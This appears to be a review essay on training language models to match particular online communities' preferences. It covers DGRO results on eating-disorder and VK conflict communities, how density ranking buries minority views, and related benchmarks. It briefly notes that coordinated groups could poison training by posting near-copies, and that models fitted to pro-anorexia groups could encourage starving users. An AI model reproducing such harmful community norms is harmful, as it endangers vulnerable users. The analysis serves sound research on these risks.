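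Gerard and Volkova then applied DGRO to communities without preference labels. These were eating-disorder support communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialised forums, and Russian-language communities on the social network VK that document and discuss an ongoing conflict. They compared a small language model trained with DGRO against the original model, a model shown examples of the community's replies in its prompt, and a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning to imitate the community's text.

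| Community | DGRO preferred to original | DGRO preferred to examples in prompt | DGRO preferred to ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 64.1% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict, VK | 80.7% | 59.9% | 55.3% |

For the eating-disorder subreddits, DGRO's win rate over ordinary fine-tuning is 53.8% in the paper's table, the figure used here, but 58.8% in its text. With a margin of 3.1 points, 53.8% is barely above the 50% expected by chance. Much of DGRO's advantage over the original model seems to come from training on the community's text, which ordinary fine-tuning also does.

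Three other language models judged these comparisons. On 200 sampled examples, their combined verdict matched the majority of three human experts 78% of the time, which is respectable given how often the experts disagreed. But the judges assessed only whether a reply was relevant and sounded like the community, not whether it would help the person who received it. The evaluation also did not include the views of community members.

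DGRO can also produce meaningless training pairs, because one candidate always has a higher density than the other even if both are bad. In one example, people were discussing whether it is safe to buy the weight-loss drug semaglutide from pharmacies that mix their own. The method ranked a definition of the keto diet above a confused question that at least mentioned the drug.

### Why a minority's replies rank low

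Density depends on how many similar replies people have written, so DGRO tends to rank an uncommon view low even if other members respect it. Suppose there are 100 accepted replies to posts by people who have been skipping meals. Ninety offer sympathy and ten urge the poster to see a doctor. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the replies lie on a line, with the sympathetic ones at 0 and the ones about doctors at 4, and that σ is 1.

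| Candidate reply | Position | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Typical sympathetic reply | 0 | 0.90 |
| Slightly unusual sympathetic reply | 1 | 0.55 |
| Vague mixture of the two | 2 | 0.14 |
| Typical reply urging a doctor | 4 | 0.10 |

The reply about seeing a doctor loses every comparison, even to a vague mixture that no member has written. DGRO would train the model to avoid a kind of reply that the community had accepted ten times. Members, including those who wrote the sympathetic replies, might have ranked the advice to see a doctor first in a vote, but density alone cannot detect that preference.

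Using only similar posts helps if the dissenters concentrate on particular subjects, where they may be the majority, but not if they reply to the same posts as everyone else.

If the majority's 90 replies were instead spread over 15 distant themes, with six on each, the ten replies about doctors would be the densest cluster. A small group could exploit this by posting many near-copies of one message. Gerard and Volkova warn that coordinated groups could manipulate what the model learns.

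Giving the model a subreddit's name does not solve the problem either. Kumar and colleagues treat each subreddit as having a single set of preferences because Reddit does not publish individual votes. They acknowledge that models trained this way may marginalise members who disagree with the majority.

### Communities that may harm their members

Gerard and Volkova's warning that acceptance is not endorsement matters most when a community accepts something dangerous. They state that DGRO also reproduces harmful norms and misinformation, so developers have to filter the data beforehand or restrict the model afterwards.

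Eating-disorder communities show how hard that filtering could be. Lerman, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?*, collected 2.6 million tweets about dieting, body image and eating disorders. Among the groups of users who retweeted one another, several of the largest promoted anorexia and mostly retweeted their own members. Their posts expressed more sadness, fear and anger than those of most other groups, while the replies they received expressed more joy and love. A model fitted to these replies could generate warm, encouraging responses to someone who is starving.

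Critics of the pro-anorexia groups formed a separate cluster. Toxicity-detection software often flagged their posts because they swore at and insulted the people they criticised. A developer who fitted a model to these groups and then removed toxic text might therefore filter out the criticism while leaving in posts that encourage anorexia.

Lerman and colleagues found that discussions of eating disorders focused more on recovery on Reddit, which banned pro-anorexia subreddits in 2018, than on Twitter. They plausibly attribute the difference to moderation, but their sampling may have exaggerated it, because they searched Twitter for terms that promote eating disorders and chose Reddit data by subreddit. Either way, a model fitted to the remaining subreddits reflects Reddit's policy as well as the members' own norms.

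A model can learn a community's beliefs along with its tone. Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, trained copies of the model Llama 3 on up to 10,000 tweets from each of six diet and body-image communities. They then gave each copy a clinical screening questionnaire for eating disorders. Answers from the copy trained on pro-anorexia tweets indicated a high risk, while answers from the copy trained on tweets by critics of diet culture indicated the lowest. No community members took the questionnaire, so the results describe the models and not the members' health. The study used ordinary fine-tuning, but DGRO aims to fit the same kind of text more closely, so it would probably learn the beliefs too. A developer could use the same questionnaire to test a model before releasing it.

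Refusing to fit models to such communities also has drawbacks. Gerard and Volkova cite earlier work in which members found the output of ordinary models inauthentic or harmful, and people in distress may ignore advice that sounds like a leaflet. Gerard and Volkova suggest combining DGRO with outside constraints. For example, a developer could train a model to match the tone of a recovery forum and leave medical content to clinicians. They worked with clinicians when preparing their data but did not test such a combination.

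### How much separate training helps

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared separate and shared models directly. Its benchmark contains 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits, half scoring in the top 5% for their subreddit and half below the 70th percentile. Results are given as AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks high-scoring comments above low-scoring ones. Guessing would score 0.5.

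| Type of model | One model for all 15 subreddits | Separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| BERT, a language model adapted for classification | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, a newer version | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Training a separate model for each community helped only a little, and least for the better models. But each separate model learned from about 4,000 comments, while the shared model learned from about 60,000. The separate models still did slightly better, which suggests that a community's own comments are much more informative than other communities' comments.

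The larger gap was between trained models and chatbots that received only instructions. The best chatbot, GPT-4o, scored 0.62 when given the subreddit's description and the comment being answered. Part of that gap may arise because the chatbots answered only yes or no, while ModernBERT gave graded scores, which allow finer rankings. If ModernBERT's scores follow bell curves of equal width, reducing them to yes or no would lower its result from 0.74 to about 0.68.

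With basic prompts, chatbots missed more than 80% of the comments that communities had valued. The prompts probably made them too cautious by asking whether a comment was in the top 5%, when half of the test comments were. Goyal and colleagues also read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes. The model often rejected short jokes and casual swearing as low effort, and it overrated comments that sounded authoritative but fell short of the standards of expert forums such as r/AskHistorians. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, so a model trained on them would learn what these subreddits liked a decade ago.

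*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on a much wider range of communities, with 12,149 questions from 6,919 communities. In one task, a model read a profile of a community and chose which of about four replies its members had preferred. The best model was right 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Models did worse on small communities, which a general model is most likely to neglect and which have the least data for training a separate model.

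In another task, models had to identify the community that produced a set of replies and votes. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time, but it kept 92% of that accuracy when Lin and Wei hid how the votes were divided. It could apparently recognise a community from its subject matter, with little information about its preferences.

CommunityBench also tests whether models can predict how opinion divides within a community, which would matter to anyone trying to protect a minority. None did well. The correlation between predicted and estimated rankings of the replies never exceeded 0.17, where 1 would be perfect.

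The estimates have a serious weakness, however. Reddit publishes a comment's net score, and a score of 5 could mean 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes, or 100 and 95. Lin and Wei filled in the missing votes using the share of upvotes on the whole post. Two replies to the same post with the same score therefore get the same estimate, even if one split the community and the other pleased nearly everyone who voted. A model could predict these estimates perfectly and still fail to identify the replies that a large minority had downvoted.

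### When the candidate answers are too similar

People's choices reveal a difference in preferences only if the options differ in the relevant way. Suppose one group of users wants condolences that mention faith and another wants secular ones. If both candidate answers are secular, the two groups may choose the same one because it is shorter or clearer, and they will then appear to have the same preferences.

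This problem is common when a language model writes the candidates. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a Meta study, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that differed in whether they were traditional or secular, and in whether they emphasised individual freedom or economic and physical security. Preferences varied widely within each country, but the English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of them.

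Generating more answers did not solve the problem. On average, a set of four answers from one model included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a security-focused one 30% of the time. Asking the model instead to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

The more varied sets also made it easier to train models towards chosen values. Models fine-tuned on varied sets won about 70% to 90% of their comparisons with the original model, while those fine-tuned on ordinary sets won roughly half. The same AI judge chose the preferred answers for training and graded the results, so these figures show that the models learned the judge's idea of each value, which may differ somewhat from people's own.

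Zhang and colleagues used this approach to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Despite the dataset's name, the annotators do not belong to shared online communities. Unlike Reddit votes, each comparison is linked to a particular annotator, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see which people disagreed instead of guessing from a total.

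Forum data can hide differences in the same way. In Zhao and colleagues' survey, people who thought they held a minority view usually stayed silent, so voters had fewer such replies to choose from. Similarly, if a language model generates DGRO's candidates and none of them expresses a minority's view, no ranking method can recover it.

### Whose community, and where its norms apply

Fitting a separate model to each community still excludes silent readers and people who have left. Even active members may disagree widely about safety. Weld and colleagues found 47% more disagreement within subreddits about how safe they were than about the current state of other values. They suspect that members who have had bad experiences see the community as less safe than everyone else does. If so, a model of the average member would miss their complaint.

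Asking moderators for permission would not settle who speaks for the members. Weld and colleagues report that, on average, both moderators and other members wanted members to have more say in moderators' decisions, but moderators wanted a smaller increase. The averages were 0.15 for moderators and 0.35 for other members, where positive numbers mean wanting more democracy. The paper describes this difference as moderators wanting their communities to be 56.7% less democratic than other members do. Moderators may therefore be too willing to approve a model on the members' behalf.

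Even a modest improvement in fit may be worthwhile if members have asked for the tool, use it only in their own forum and can have it changed or removed. Gerard and Volkova recommend telling communities how developers use their data and consulting sensitive communities before releasing anything. They also reject using DGRO to align general-purpose models or govern a whole platform, since it could entrench the norms of groups that are already dominant.

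A general-purpose assistant has no single community to fit. Its developer could have it infer the most relevant forum from each question, and GPT-4o's results on CommunityBench suggest that models would be fairly good at this. But matching people to communities this way could expose the most vulnerable to norms that are likely to hurt them. For example, a teenager who asks how to lose weight quickly might be matched to a pro-anorexia group because the question resembles the posts there, even though the teenager never chose to join it.

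Developers could instead let users choose which community's model to use. Goyal and colleagues propose something similar for news feeds, where people could switch between filters fitted to different communities. This would work well for preferences about humour or length. But it would not protect other people affected by an answer, and an eating disorder may influence which filter someone chooses. In such cases, the developer needs a standard from outside the chosen community, and has to justify it to people who belong to none of the communities.
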